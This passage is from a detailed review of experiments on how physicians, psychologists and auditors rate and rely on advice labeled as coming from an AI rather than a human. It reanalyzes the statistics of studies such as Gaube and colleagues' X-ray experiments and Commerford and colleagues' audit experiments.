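When the advice gave a wrong diagnosis, rejecting it counted as a correct diagnosis, even if the physician replaced it with another wrong one. Accepting it "with a slight modification" counted as an error, even if the modification was good. The scores are therefore an imperfect measure of diagnostic skill but a fairly good measure of reliance, since they record whether the physician followed the advice.

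The wrong advice may have contributed to the label discount. A physician who noticed both errors had seen a supposedly expert advisor fail on two patients out of eight. In their follow-up, Gaube and colleagues raise the possibility that participants were less forgiving of these errors when they thought an AI had made them. That would fit what Dietvorst and colleagues found in people who had seen a statistical model make mistakes. Some of the discount would then be a response to the AI's apparent record, not to the label alone. Because the cases came in random order, researchers could test this by checking whether radiologists rated the AI lower before they reached the first wrong diagnosis.

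The radiologists were also fairly junior. They averaged seven years of experience, about 68% were between 25 and 34 years old, and some were residents, who are still in training. More experienced radiologists made more accurate diagnoses, so a more senior group might have caught more of the errors.

Nothing serious depended on the answers, either. The researchers told participants to expect the whole study to take 10 to 15 minutes, which leaves less than two minutes per patient, and the reward was entry in a raffle. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that physicians may have looked less carefully than they would in a hospital, but point out that some got every case right.

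### Why lower ratings might leave decisions unchanged

Participants in this experiment often rated advice low and accepted it anyway, and not only because of labels. Radiologists rated wrong advice at least a point lower than correct advice but still accepted half of the wrong advice. Physicians were also less confident in their diagnoses when those diagnoses were wrong, so many seem to have had doubts they didn't act on. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a 2026 pilot study of mostly nurses, participants also trusted wrong AI recommendations less than correct ones, on average, but accepted half of the wrong ones. The study suggests that people may accept a recommendation they doubt because it seems plausible, saves effort or is hard to verify.

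The experiment's answer format may have added to this. Physicians could agree with a diagnosis in one click, but had to supply an alternative to disagree. A physician who slightly doubted the advice but had no better idea could rate it lower and still accept the diagnosis.

Gaube and colleagues suggest that the discount, only about 0.4 standard deviations, may have been too small to change decisions. A rough calculation makes this less convincing. Wrong advice lowered radiologists' ratings by about 1.1 points and their acceptance by 41 percentage points. At the same rate, the 0.38-point label discount on wrong advice would have made radiologists accept it about 14 percentage points less often when it was labeled as AI. An experiment of this size would have detected such a drop about two times in three, which isn't enough to rule it out. The comparison is also crude, because a radiologist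 who sees that a rib isn't broken lowers the rating and rejects the diagnosis for the same reason. Still, it suggests that a one-point drop in ratings may reduce acceptance less when the label causes it than when an error does.

Even large differences in ratings can leave behavior unchanged. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants talked with an AI chatbot or another person about how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to charity. They rated the chatbot's advice much higher, by about 0.9 standard deviations for quality, but the amounts they gave did not differ significantly (£25.80 on average after talking to the chatbot and £28.30 after talking to a person). The study did not test the same advice under different labels, and a donation has no correct answer. But Maier and colleagues' explanation could also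 apply to the radiologists. The chatbot and the human advisors suggested almost the same amount when they suggested one. The two advisors in the X-ray experiment also recommended the same diagnoses, so physicians who acted on the recommendation would have made similar decisions whatever they thought of its source.

Anchoring is another possibility, because physicians saw the suggested diagnosis along with the X-ray, whereas doctors who consult a colleague have usually looked at the case themselves first. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of this order on 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings using a real AI system. Some saw the AI's conclusions from the start, and others only after recording their own. When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw its conclusions from the start agreed 71% of the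 time, compared with 65% for those who had judged first.

Seeing the AI's answer early helped when it was right and hurt when it was wrong. On the findings where the researchers expected radiologists to disagree least, those who saw the AI's conclusions immediately were right 96% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 94% for those who judged first. When the AI was wrong, the figures were 62% and 66%. Radiologists who judged first revised only 70 of 10,560 judgments after seeing the AI's conclusions. These differences in accuracy are uncertain because there were so few participants. For findings that needed urgent care, the order barely affected how often radiologists agreed with the AI's flags.

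Other experiments have had mixed results. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, a 2026 experiment with trainee teachers, found the effect its title describes. But teachers who judged first also committed themselves to an answer and had a chance to review it, so the order alone may not explain the result. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) had 70 physicians work through difficult cases with an AI system. Overall scores did not differ significantly between those who consulted it at the start (85%) and those who consulted it after forming their own view (82%). But the AI alone scored at least as high as either group, so anchoring on its answers would mostly have helped, and the study provides little evidence about anchoring on wrong advice.

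Anchoring could explain why physicians accepted so much wrong advice. It could also explain why the label had no detectable effect, but only if a diagnosis labeled as AI anchored physicians about as strongly as one attributed to Dr. Johnson. This could happen if the suggestion directs physicians' attention to certain features before they think about who made it. Fogliato and colleagues can't test this because all their advice came from an AI and carried no other label.

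The idea that the ratings weren't sincere has some support, because clinicians may feel professional pressure not to depend on AI. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, asked 276 clinicians to judge a physician in a short scenario. They rated the physician's clinical skill at 5.93 out of 7 when the scenario didn't mention AI, 4.99 when the physician used generative AI only to verify a decision, and 3.79 when it was the main tool for making decisions. The same clinicians considered the technology useful, so clinicians can have a fairly good opinion of AI and still disapprove of colleagues who rely on it.

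This is only indirect support. The X-ray experiment was anonymous, which should have reduced the pressure to impress anyone. Each physician also saw only one label, so nobody had to rate the AI against a human colleague.

A simpler explanation is that physicians thought less of the AI as an advisor without thinking less of its diagnoses. A drop of about 1.1 points on each of the two questions about the advisor would be enough to lower the average by 0.53, with no change in the other ratings. *People devalue generative AI's competence but not its advice* (Böhm, Jörling and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar split in three experiments with 2,304 Americans, who read suggestions for dealing with problems such as climate change or quitting smoking. When participants knew that an AI had written the text, they rated its author as less competent, but they did not rate the text lower or say they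 were less willing to share it. In the two experiments about personal problems, they were also no less willing to follow the suggestions.

Radiologists may differ from lay readers of self-help advice, and their answers to the four questions were closely related (Cronbach's α, a measure of how consistently people answer a set of questions, was at least 0.89). This makes it less likely that the label affected answers to only two of the questions, but doesn't rule it out. Physicians who trust an advisor more than others do can also agree with it more, even if the label changes only the average level of trust. Gaube and colleagues published their data, so other researchers can check by comparing the labels on each question separately.

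## Later experiments with clinicians

Two years after collecting the data for their first X-ray experiment, Gaube and colleagues repeated it using only correct advice, and the label discount in the ratings disappeared. They recruited 106 radiologists and 117 physicians trained in internal or emergency medicine, and reused the eight patients, the two advisors (CHEST-AI and Dr. S. Johnson) and the four rating questions. Each physician again saw only one label. In half of each physician's cases, the researchers also added arrows pointing to the area of the X-ray that supported the diagnosis.

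### The X-ray experiment without errors

Radiologists rated the advice 0.02 points higher on the seven-point scale when it had the AI label, and the other physicians rated it 0.04 points lower. Neither difference was close to significant. (The paper's abstract states that physicians rated AI advice higher than human advice, but its own regression puts the difference at 0.03 points, with p = 0.771.)

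An experiment of this size could still have missed a small discount. The published variances imply a 95% confidence interval for radiologists of about −0.26 to +0.30 points, which includes a discount of a quarter of a point but excludes one of 0.53 points, the size of the original discount.

The results for diagnoses were the opposite. Because the advice was always correct, a physician got the diagnosis right by accepting it, so accuracy measured reliance on the advice. In a model that included both groups, the AI label roughly doubled the odds of accepting the advice (odds ratio 2.10, 95% confidence interval 1.22 to 3.59). For a typical non-radiologist and a typical case, this corresponds to a rise in the probability of acceptance from about 85% to 92%.

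That odds ratio applies only to advice without arrows, because the model estimates the label's effect separately for X-rays with and without them. With arrows, the odds ratio is about 1.2 (2.10 × 0.57), although the difference between the two odds ratios was not significant (p = 0.139).

When the two groups were analyzed separately, radiologists were right 3.15 percentage points more often under the AI label (p = 0.155) and the other physicians 4.22 points more often (p = 0.129). These results don't contradict the combined one, because each group supplied only about half of the data and the separate comparisons averaged over advice with and without arrows.

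Physicians therefore relied on the AI at least as much as on the human, and possibly more. The AI label didn't necessarily improve their judgment, though. All the advice in this experiment was correct, so a physician who accepted everything would have scored 100%, but doing the same would have been harmful if some of the advice had been wrong. Gaube and colleagues believe that their participants would also have failed to dismiss wrong advice, since physicians did about equally well with correct advice in both experiments (p = 0.09). But we can't infer how often people would accept wrong advice from how often they accept correct advice.

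Radiologists were also 0.32 points more confident in their diagnoses, on a seven-point scale, when the advice was labeled as AI, while the other physicians' confidence hardly differed (0.06 points). The reported p-value for radiologists is below 0.0001, but the calculation appears to treat each radiologist's six answers as independent. Adjusting for some people being generally more confident than others brings it closer to 0.01, which is still reasonable evidence of an effect.

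Gaube and colleagues suggest that radiologists may expect an AI to examine X-rays differently from a person, so that its agreement gives them extra confirmation. If the AI does work differently, this reasoning is sound. Two readers who make unrelated mistakes will rarely agree on the same wrong answer, so their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement between two readers with the same blind spots. But an AI trained on radiologists' reports could share their blind spots, and then its agreement would reassure them more than it should.

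### Do physicians penalize an AI more for visible errors?

Gaube and colleagues think the discount may have disappeared because the errors did. To compare similar cases, they took only correct advice without arrows from both experiments. The average ratings were:

| Label | First experiment (two of eight suggestions wrong) | Second experiment (all correct) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 4.96 | 5.28 |
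| Human | 5.28 | 5.26 |

Physicians rated correct AI advice significantly lower when they had also received wrong advice, while their ratings of correct human advice barely changed. Gaube and colleagues take this as evidence that people are less lenient with an AI that errs than with a human who does.

The human label makes this comparison more convincing than a simple before-and-after one, because if the later physicians had just been more generous, they would have rated Dr. Johnson higher too. But the claim is that errors lower the AI's ratings more than the human's, and the researchers report a test only of the change in the AI's ratings. The two changes differ by 0.34 points. Based on the variances in the second experiment, the standard error of that difference is about 0.15, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.63. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the pattern,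 but the true effect could be very small.

A bigger problem is that nobody randomly assigned physicians to see errors. Anything that improved their opinion of AI in particular during the two years between the experiments would produce the same results. Gaube and colleagues compared the two samples' attitudes toward AI and self-reported knowledge of it, and found nothing that would explain the result. But they assessed attitudes with only three broad statements, such as that AI will make most people's lives better, and knowledge with a single question. A radiologist could have come to trust chest X-ray software without changing any of those answers.

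The arrows are another possible explanation. Physicians in the second experiment saw them on half their cases, and an AI that can point to the abnormality may seem more competent on the other cases too. Arrows from Dr. Johnson might matter less, because people already assume that a radiologist can point to what they found.

The first experiment offers mixed support for the idea that errors caused the discount. The radiologists' discount was, if anything, smaller for wrong advice than for correct advice, whereas one might expect the opposite if physicians judge an AI's errors more harshly. On the other hand, radiologists caught more of the errors than the other physicians did and had the larger label discount, although the difference in discounts could easily be chance. Physicians may also penalize the advisor instead of the faulty advice, which would lower every rating they gave after noticing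 a mistake, including ratings of correct advice.

If this explanation is right, the original discount looks less like prejudice, because it would have begun with radiologists checking the advice and finding real mistakes. They would then have trusted the AI's other advice less than they trusted a colleague with the same record, which would still be unfair to the AI's correct advice. To test this, researchers would need to randomly vary both the label and the presence of errors in a single experiment.

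### Doses in intensive care

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, compared AI advice with information about other doctors' decisions. They asked 86 intensive-care doctors to treat patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each patient, the doctor chose the next hour's doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure.

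After four practice cases, each doctor treated 12 patients, with different patients in each of four conditions. In one condition, the doctor saw only the medical data. In the others, the doctor also saw what other doctors had prescribed in similar cases, a dose suggested by a system called AI Clinician, or that dose with the five patient characteristics that contributed most to it. The table shows how far the average doses moved, in either direction, from those that doctors chose for the same patients without advice.

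| Information shown | Change in fluid (ml per hour) | Change in vasopressor (mcg/kg per minute) | Time per case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical data only | – | – | 83 seconds |
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 | 83 seconds |
| AI dose | 90 | 0.05 | 79 seconds |
| AI dose with explanation | 85 | 0.05 | 83 seconds |

The changes were significant for both drugs when doctors saw the AI's dose, with or without the explanation, and for neither drug when they saw other doctors' doses. The experiment did not present the same advice under different labels, so this result does not show that the doctors trusted the AI more than their peers. The peer information was a chart showing the spread of real past doses, while the AI gave a single number, and the two often pointed to different doses.

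The researchers had chosen some patients because the AI disagreed with normal practice. They picked 12 of the 24 patients by hand, and for nine of those, the AI's dose of at least one drug was unlike what doctors had given. Doctors who see a chart of normal practice have little reason to depart from it, however much they respect their colleagues. A fair comparison would have to divide each change in dose by the distance between the doctor's usual dose and the suggested one, as the formula for weight on advice does. Nagendran and colleagues themselves caution that the two sources are not directly comparable.

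The paper also doesn't report a direct test comparing the AI's influence with the peers'. The fluid changes varied a lot, with standard deviations of 86 ml for peers and 83 ml for the AI. If those figures describe variation among the 24 patients, the 20 ml difference between the two averages is smaller than its standard error.

The experiment also showed a gap between how doctors rated AI and how much they relied on it. Afterwards, the doctors rated how likely they would be to use an AI system for sepsis prescriptions. Senior doctors gave an average of 2.16 out of 5 and the others 2.55, both below the midpoint, even though the AI had just changed their prescriptions. Doctors who had been more enthusiastic about AI beforehand did not choose doses significantly closer to the AI's, and those who found the explanations more useful did not follow the explained advice more closely.

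Doctors took about as long when they saw an AI's suggestion as when they didn't (p = 0.574), so there is no sign in the times that they did extra checking. But a suggestion might save a doctor time in choosing a dose, and the doctor might spend that time examining the patient's data. This wouldn't show up in the total time, which is one reason other researchers have used eye tracking in intensive care. The experiment also can't measure content sensitivity, because doctors don't agree on what the right doses would have been.

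### Showing and hiding the author

Another way to study labels is to have some clinicians judge a text knowing who wrote it and others judge the same text without knowing. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, did this on a small scale with physicians. They took 150 questions patients had posted on a telemedicine site, along with the replies from the site's doctors, and generated another answer to each with text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 from before ChatGPT. The quality of its answers is therefore a poor guide to current systems.

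Three physicians rated all the answers knowing whether each came from a doctor or an AI. Six others rated them without knowing, each seeing one answer per question. The physicians answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether each answer was accurate and whether it was complete. The researchers scored these replies as 3, 2 and 1 and added up the scores from three physicians, so each answer got a total between 3 and 9 for accuracy and another for completeness.

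| Answers and measure | Author hidden (six physicians) | Author shown (three physicians) | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI, accuracy | 8.11 | 7.00 | −1.11 |
| Doctors, accuracy | 8.24 | 8.12 | −0.12 |
| AI, completeness | 7.23 | 6.29 | −0.94 |
| Doctors, completeness | 7.43 | 7.29 | −0.13 |

Physicians who didn't know who had written the answers rated the AI's about as highly as the doctors'. Those who did know rated the AI's answers much lower. The difference of 1.11 points in accuracy amounts to 0.37 points per physician, as if about one rating in three had dropped from "yes" to "maybe" or from "maybe" to "no". The physicians who knew can't simply have been stricter overall, because both groups gave the doctors' answers almost the same scores.

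The effect is large and the p-values are tiny (about 0.0000001 for the interaction in accuracy), but the p-values come from treating the 150 answers as the sample. They show that these three physicians judged the AI's answers differently from those six, not that physicians in general would. One unusually harsh physician could have produced the whole accuracy gap by rating the AI's answers 1.1 points lower on the three-point scale.

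The researchers also did not randomly assign physicians to the two groups. The three who knew who had written the answers had been asked to validate AI-generated answers in an earlier stage of the study, and rated the doctors' answers only later. Asking people to validate an AI's work invites them to look for faults, so the difference may reflect that task as well as the label.

It is also unclear whether the physicians who knew that an AI had written the answers marked down good ones, or read more carefully and found real mistakes that the others missed. The study had no independent judgment of which answers were accurate, so its results cannot show which happened.

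This matters for the paper's main claim that lay people trust inaccurate AI answers too much. Shekar and colleagues classed 44% of the AI's answers as low in accuracy, based on ratings from four physicians who knew that an AI had written them. The physicians who didn't know gave the same 150 answers an average of 8.11 out of 9. A score of 7 was enough to count as highly accurate, so their ratings would have put most of the answers in the high-accuracy group. If the label unfairly lowered the first physicians' ratings, some of the "inaccurate" advice that lay people trusted may have been fine.

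Shekar and colleagues randomly assigned labels in one of their experiments with lay people. A hundred participants read answers labeled as written by a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by AI. They rated the trustworthiness of the high-accuracy AI answers at 4.55 out of 5 with the doctor label and 4.10 with the AI label. For the low-accuracy answers, the ratings were 4.09 and 3.93, not a significant difference. The AI label therefore seems to have reduced trust mostly in the better answers, whereas selective discounting would reduce it mostly in the worse ones. However, this inference depends on the doubtful accuracy classes, and the researchers don't report testing the interaction between label and accuracy. The labels didn't significantly affect how willing people said they were to follow the advice.

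Two other studies compared ratings with the author hidden and shown, and found smaller effects or none. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (2026), physicians were equally satisfied with answers from large language models in both conditions, with a median of 4 out of 5 (p = 0.90). But the two conditions used different answers. Physicians generated the answers with a known source by questioning the models themselves, while someone else generated the answers with a hidden source. People may prefer answers to questions they worded themselves, which could offset a discount for the AI label.

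Jain, Pareek and Carlbring (2024), in *Revealing the source*, had 140 people rate mental health advice from ChatGPT and human professionals without knowing which was which. Six months later, 111 of them rated the same messages again, this time knowing who wrote each one. Authenticity ratings shifted toward the human answers by about 0.45 standard deviations, but ratings of professionalism and practicality did not. It makes sense that authenticity would be most affected, since it depends partly on who wrote the message. However, the passage of time could also have contributed, because the study had no group that rated the messages again without learning who wrote them.

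Clinicians can also be more critical than lay people of AI writing that isn't labeled as AI. Skjuve, Følstad and Brandtzaeg (2026), in *ChatGPT as a mental health advisory service*, gave 123 young people and 31 health professionals pairs of answers to young people's questions, one by GPT-4 and one by a professional, without showing who wrote which. The young people found GPT-4's answers more relevant and useful. The professionals had no strong preference, and often complained that answers were too detailed or lacked empathy. A clinician who gives a low rating to advice that an AI actually wrote may therefore be reacting to its content rather than its label.

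### When clinicians guess the author

In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* (Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues, 2025), 43 licensed psychologists and psychotherapists compared replies to six readers' letters from a Swedish newspaper's advice column. Each letter had two replies, the published one by an expert and one from a system based on GPT-4. Without being told who had written which, the clinicians rated the replies for scientific quality and three kinds of empathy on scales from 1 to 5. They also guessed whether an AI or an expert had written each reply, and were right 45% of the time, no better than chance.

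The ratings look completely different depending on whether one groups the replies by their real author or by their guessed author:

| Measure | Really AI | Really expert | Guessed AI | Guessed expert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scientific quality | 3.46 | 3.21 | 2.93 | 3.75 |
| Emotional empathy | 3.45 | 3.05 | 2.42 | 4.12 |
| Cognitive empathy | 3.67 | 3.39 | 2.91 | 4.19 |
| Motivational empathy | 3.66 | 3.27 | 2.83 | 4.13 |

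The clinicians rated the AI's replies at least as highly as the experts', and significantly higher for emotional and motivational empathy. But they gave much lower ratings to replies they *thought* came from an AI. Franke Föyen and colleagues interpret this as a bias in favor of experts.

Psychologists may rate a reply lower because they believe an AI wrote it, but the opposite order of events could produce the same results. A psychologist who reads a cold, generic reply may dislike it and also guess from its coldness that an AI wrote it. Assigning the labels at random rules this out, because the quality of the advice then can't affect which label it gets.

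Clinicians whose ratings are unbiased could still produce a gap if they rate two replies and then guess that the AI wrote the one they found less empathetic. If the two ratings vary independently and follow a bell curve, the replies guessed to be human will score about 1.1 standard deviations higher on average. For emotional empathy in this study, that is about 1.4 points, compared with an observed gap of 1.7. Most of the apparent bias could therefore come from clinicians expecting AI to write badly, even if this expectation didn't change any ratings.

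The sizes of the gaps also fit this explanation. The gap was largest for emotional empathy, which many people think machines lack and would naturally use as a clue, and smallest for scientific quality. But a real bias against AI could also be strongest for empathy, so the pattern doesn't show which explanation is right.

In *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025), five internal medicine physicians read pairs of diagnostic discussions, one by an AI system called CaBot and one by an expert writing in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They identified the author correctly in 26% of 62 attempts (95% confidence interval 17% to 38%), significantly worse than chance. They also rated CaBot's discussions higher for overall quality and for how well each possible diagnosis was justified. If they assumed that the better text was the human's, that would explain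 why they did worse than chance. One physician thought a CaBot text was human partly because it was "well reasoned".

Even so, the physicians guessed the authors before they gave their ratings, so a guess based on style could have affected the rating.

Clinicians can sometimes tell which answers came from an AI, and in those cases hiding the author doesn't remove the label's influence. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a 2025 comparison of physicians' and ChatGPT's answers to questions about medication, all three evaluators could reliably identify ChatGPT's answers. The evaluators were also authors of the paper, which acknowledges that a bias against AI may have affected their assessments. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), therapists and users correctly identified who wrote both answers to a question 45% to 60% of the time, compared with 16% by chance. Whether they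 were correct had no significant effect on their evaluations. This is weak evidence against a label effect, because recognizing an AI's answer might lower its rating while recognizing a therapist's might raise it, and the two effects could cancel out.

Researchers could separate these explanations by asking clinicians to guess who wrote each reply, then showing them a new set of replies with randomly assigned labels. If clinicians rated the new replies about the same under either label, the large differences in ratings between guessed authors would mostly reflect how clinicians guess.

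### Has the 2021 discount been replicated?

No later experiment has clearly replicated the discount in radiologists' ratings. The only close repetition, by Gaube and colleagues themselves, found essentially no discount. Averaging the two results for radiologists, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a discount of about 0.23 points (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.44). That average means little if the discount depends on physicians noticing errors, because the discount would then be larger for an AI that makes visible mistakes and close to zero for one that doesn't.

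Physicians' judgments of accuracy and completeness in the study by Shekar and colleagues are the strongest later sign of a discount, but only three physicians knew who had written the answers. The large gaps in the Swedish study can't count as a replication because the clinicians chose the labels themselves.

Earlier experiments had not established a discount in physicians' decisions that later ones could replicate. The first X-ray experiment didn't detect one, and in the second, physicians were if anything more likely to accept correct advice when it was labeled as AI. The second experiment included no wrong advice, so it didn't test whether physicians would also be more likely to accept wrong advice labeled as AI.

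## Auditors given the same evidence from a specialist or an AI system

It is still unclear whether an AI label makes physicians follow advice less. It has made auditors do so in several experiments.

An auditor checks whether a company's accounts give a fair picture of its finances. Some of the figures are estimates. A bank, for example, has to estimate how much of its lending will not be repaid and set aside an allowance for those losses. A larger allowance lowers the bank's reported profit, so managers may prefer a small one. Auditors often lack the expertise to make such estimates themselves, so valuation specialists at the audit firm may produce an independent figure.

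If the specialists conclude that the allowance is $28 million too small, the auditor can propose that the bank add the whole amount, part of it or nothing. A smaller adjustment means less reliance on the specialists. This measure works like the weight on advice in the weight-guessing task, with the client's figure in place of the first guess. An auditor who proposes adding $14 million gives the specialists' evidence a weight of 0.5.

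An auditor who discounts this evidence moves closer to the client's figure, which auditors are supposed to question. Accepting the specialists' figure without examining it is also risky. According to a notice from the SEC, the US securities regulator, an auditor who doesn't properly evaluate a specialist's work may fail to detect a material misstatement, meaning an error large enough to matter to investors.

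### A bank's loan losses

Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Man Versus Machine*, tested whether auditors propose smaller adjustments when contradictory evidence comes from an AI rather than a specialist. The 2019 working paper, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, describes an experiment with 170 audit seniors from the four largest accounting firms. They averaged about four years' experience, and only 4% had worked with an AI system on an audit.

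The auditors reviewed the accounts of an imaginary bank whose loan loss allowance was $28 million too small, according to evidence from their firm. They all received the same evidence, but some read that it came from the firm's internal valuation specialists and others that it came from the firm's AI, the "Amadeus System". Both groups also read that the firm considered the source's predictions reasonably accurate and had approved its use for audit evidence.

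The bank and the audit firm disagreed about the value of the property that borrowers had pledged as security. Both accepted that prices had risen since the last appraisals, but the bank assumed a larger rise. The researchers also varied how the bank had arrived at its values. In one version, loan officers and credit analysts had relied on their own judgment and on brokers' opinions. In the other, the bank had applied detailed monthly price indices for each city. The values were the same in both versions, and the second method only looked more objective. The audit firm had examined three price indices, and the bank had left out the one least favorable to it.

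The auditors proposed these average adjustments, in millions of dollars:

| How the bank valued the property | Human label | AI label | Label discount |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff judgment | 22.13 | 19.94 | 2.19 |
| Price indices | 19.81 | 11.20 | 8.61 |

When the bank had used price indices, auditors adopted 71% of the $28 million correction if they thought people had produced it, but 40% if they thought an AI had. The label made no significant difference when the bank had relied on staff judgment.

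Averaged over both versions, the AI label lowered the adjustment by $5.4 million. The published test statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of about $2.2 million to $8.6 million, which is good evidence that the label changed auditors' decisions and not only their ratings.

The evidence that the discount depends on the bank's method is weaker. The two discounts differ by $6.4 million, but the confidence interval for that difference runs from about $0.1 million to $12.8 million. (Commerford and colleagues report an interaction with p = 0.02, but this is a one-sided value, which counts only differences in the direction they predicted. The two-sided value is 0.047. The p-values below are two-sided too.)

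The result also depends on which auditors are counted. The researchers excluded 29 of the 199 auditors who responded for misremembering either the source of the evidence or the bank's method. With everyone included, the interaction is no longer significant (p ≈ 0.32). The researchers argue that inattentive participants only add noise, which is plausible. But the exclusions removed about 26% of the auditors who saw the AI label with the price indices, and only 6% of those who saw the human label with staff judgment. Such uneven exclusions can create differences between groups that random assignment is meant to prevent.

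### Why the AI's evidence counted for less

The label doesn't seem to have changed what auditors thought of the bank's evidence. They rated it higher in quality when the bank had used price indices, whether their own firm had used a specialist or an AI system. But auditors who rated the bank's evidence more highly proposed smaller adjustments under the AI label, a link that was weak under the human label. The auditors gave these ratings after choosing an adjustment, so some may have been justifying their choice.

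Auditors in the AI group were also more concerned about their source's knowledge and expertise, and these concerns seem to explain a good part of the discount. When Commerford and colleagues adjusted for them, the F statistic for the label's average effect, which measures how clearly the effect stands out from chance variation, fell from 11.29 to 4.06 (p = 0.046). They nevertheless conclude that the concerns don't drive their results, because the label still had an effect after the adjustment. If auditors doubted a new system's expertise in property values, they were using the label as evidence of reliability, which can be reasonable. Their firm had vouched for the system, but only as "reasonably accurate".

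Auditors in the AI group also thought they were less likely to convince the bank's managers to change the estimate. An auditor who expects the managers to resist might propose a smaller change even while fully believing the AI's figure.

Managers may be easier to convince than the auditors expected. *How Do Financial Executives Respond to the Use of Artificial Intelligence* describes an experiment in which managers decided how far to move their company's valuation of a patent toward the auditors' figure. According to the Wisconsin School of Business, the researchers told the managers that their company used either human specialists or an AI for its reporting, and that the audit firm's estimate came from either a human or an AI. Managers whose company used AI made larger adjustments when the auditors had used it too.

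Differences between the tasks could explain why the label affected auditors' decisions but had no detectable effect on whether radiologists gave the right diagnosis. An auditor can express slight doubt by taking a few million dollars off the adjustment, whereas a physician has to accept or reject a diagnosis. The auditor also already has another figure to use, while a physician who rejects a diagnosis has to come up with a new one. Auditors are trained to review estimates but not to value property, so they may be no better able to check the specialists' figure than emergency physicians are to check a radiologist's reading.

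### A brief or a detailed explanation

*Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists* (Commerford and Holman, 2022; later titled *Tell Me More?*) varied how much auditors could learn about the specialist's reasoning. The participants were 98 audit managers, one rank above seniors, with about seven years' experience on average.

The managers audited an imaginary insurance company that had set aside $560 million for future claims. Their firm's specialist put the figure at $588 million, again a gap of $28 million. Most of the disagreement was about how much people would drive, because people who drive more have more accidents. The company expected travel in 2021 to stay 16% below its level before the pandemic, since many people would keep working from home. The specialist expected it to be only 10% below.

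All the managers received a memo setting out the specialist's method, main assumption and conclusion. About half the managers' memos also included some 200 words of reasons why travel would recover, such as the easing of government restrictions and a shift from public transport to private cars. The memo came from either the firm's internal valuation group or its AI system, and the wording was the same for both sources except for the source's name.

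The average adjustments, in millions of dollars, were:

| Explanation | Human label | AI label | Label discount |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brief | 19.20 | 12.76 | 6.44 |
| Detailed | 15.74 | 16.66 | −0.92 |

Managers relied on the AI significantly less than on the human specialists when the memo was brief (p = 0.04), but relied on the two about equally when it was detailed (p = 0.76). The extra detail raised the average adjustment for the AI by $3.90 million and lowered it for the human specialists by $3.46 million.

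The AI label had the most effect when the managers could see little of the reasoning behind the advice, as the elaboration likelihood model predicts. If they had discounted the AI because they found faults in its reasoning, the discount should have been larger when they could see more of it. This pattern is relevant to whether experts who are skeptical of AI check what it tells them.

The evidence for this pattern is weak. Neither the rise for the AI (p = 0.20) nor the fall for the human specialists (p of about 0.26) is significant by itself. The interaction between label and detail has a p-value of 0.09, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −$1.2 million to $15.9 million. With the detailed memo, the discount could still have been as large as $5 million.

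Commerford and Holman rely on a different test, a planned contrast with p = 0.04, which they describe as strong support for the whole predicted pattern. The contrast gives a weight of +1 to the group with the human label and the brief memo, −1 to the group with the AI label and the brief memo, and 0 to both groups with the detailed memo, so it compares only $19.20 million with $12.76 million. It shows a discount when the memo was brief, but it can't show that detail made the discount smaller. The researchers also report that the two groups with the detailed memo fell close to their predictions, which fits their theory but is not strong evidence with about 25 people in each group.

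The average discount is better established than either interaction. Both experiments involved a $28 million gap, so their results can be combined. Weighting each result by its precision gives an average discount of about $4.5 million (95% confidence interval $1.9 million to $7.0 million), or roughly a sixth of the gap. Commerford worked on both studies, so a replication by an independent team would be useful.

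### Did the managers check the explanation?

Commerford and Holman conclude that auditors who can think harder about the evidence base their decisions on it rather than on superficial factors. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because it presented the specialist's evidence as sound in every condition. It can show whether managers respond to the amount of detail, but not whether they can tell good reasoning from bad.

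A longer explanation can also persuade people who don't check it. Some of the reasons in the detailed memo were weak. One was that park visits had peaked in July 2020 at about 64% above a baseline taken over five weeks in January and February, when far fewer people go to parks anyway. Another was a rise in air travel, which has little to do with car accidents. A manager who checked the list carefully might well have trusted the estimate less. Perhaps some did, since reliance on the human specialists fell, but the same list seems to have made the AI more convincing.

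*How good they think their tools are can impact auditor judgment* (Accounting Today, 2025) reports on an experiment in which researchers found signs of a halo effect, where a good impression of one thing spreads to others that may be unrelated. The researchers warn that believing a data analysis tool is sophisticated may bias auditors' judgments.

The direct evidence that detail made the managers think harder is weak. Those with the detailed memo took somewhat longer (p ≈ 0.19), but they also had more to read. They reported understanding the specialist's process slightly better (p ≈ 0.12). They also used slightly more words such as "how", "when" and "what" when explaining their adjustments (1.25% of all words, compared with 0.91%, p ≈ 0.18), which the researchers treat as a sign of deeper thought. But the paper's example of an explanation rich in such words comes from a manager who favors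 the full adjustment because the valuation group specializes in these estimates, which is a reason to trust the source whatever the memo contained.

Managers also rated the detailed memo's assumptions as more subjective when the memo came from people (5.63 out of 7) than when it came from the AI (4.29, p ≈ 0.001), although the assumptions were identical. So the label still affected how they read the memo, even though the adjustments were equal. They may have had different doubts about the two sources that reduced the adjustment by similar amounts.

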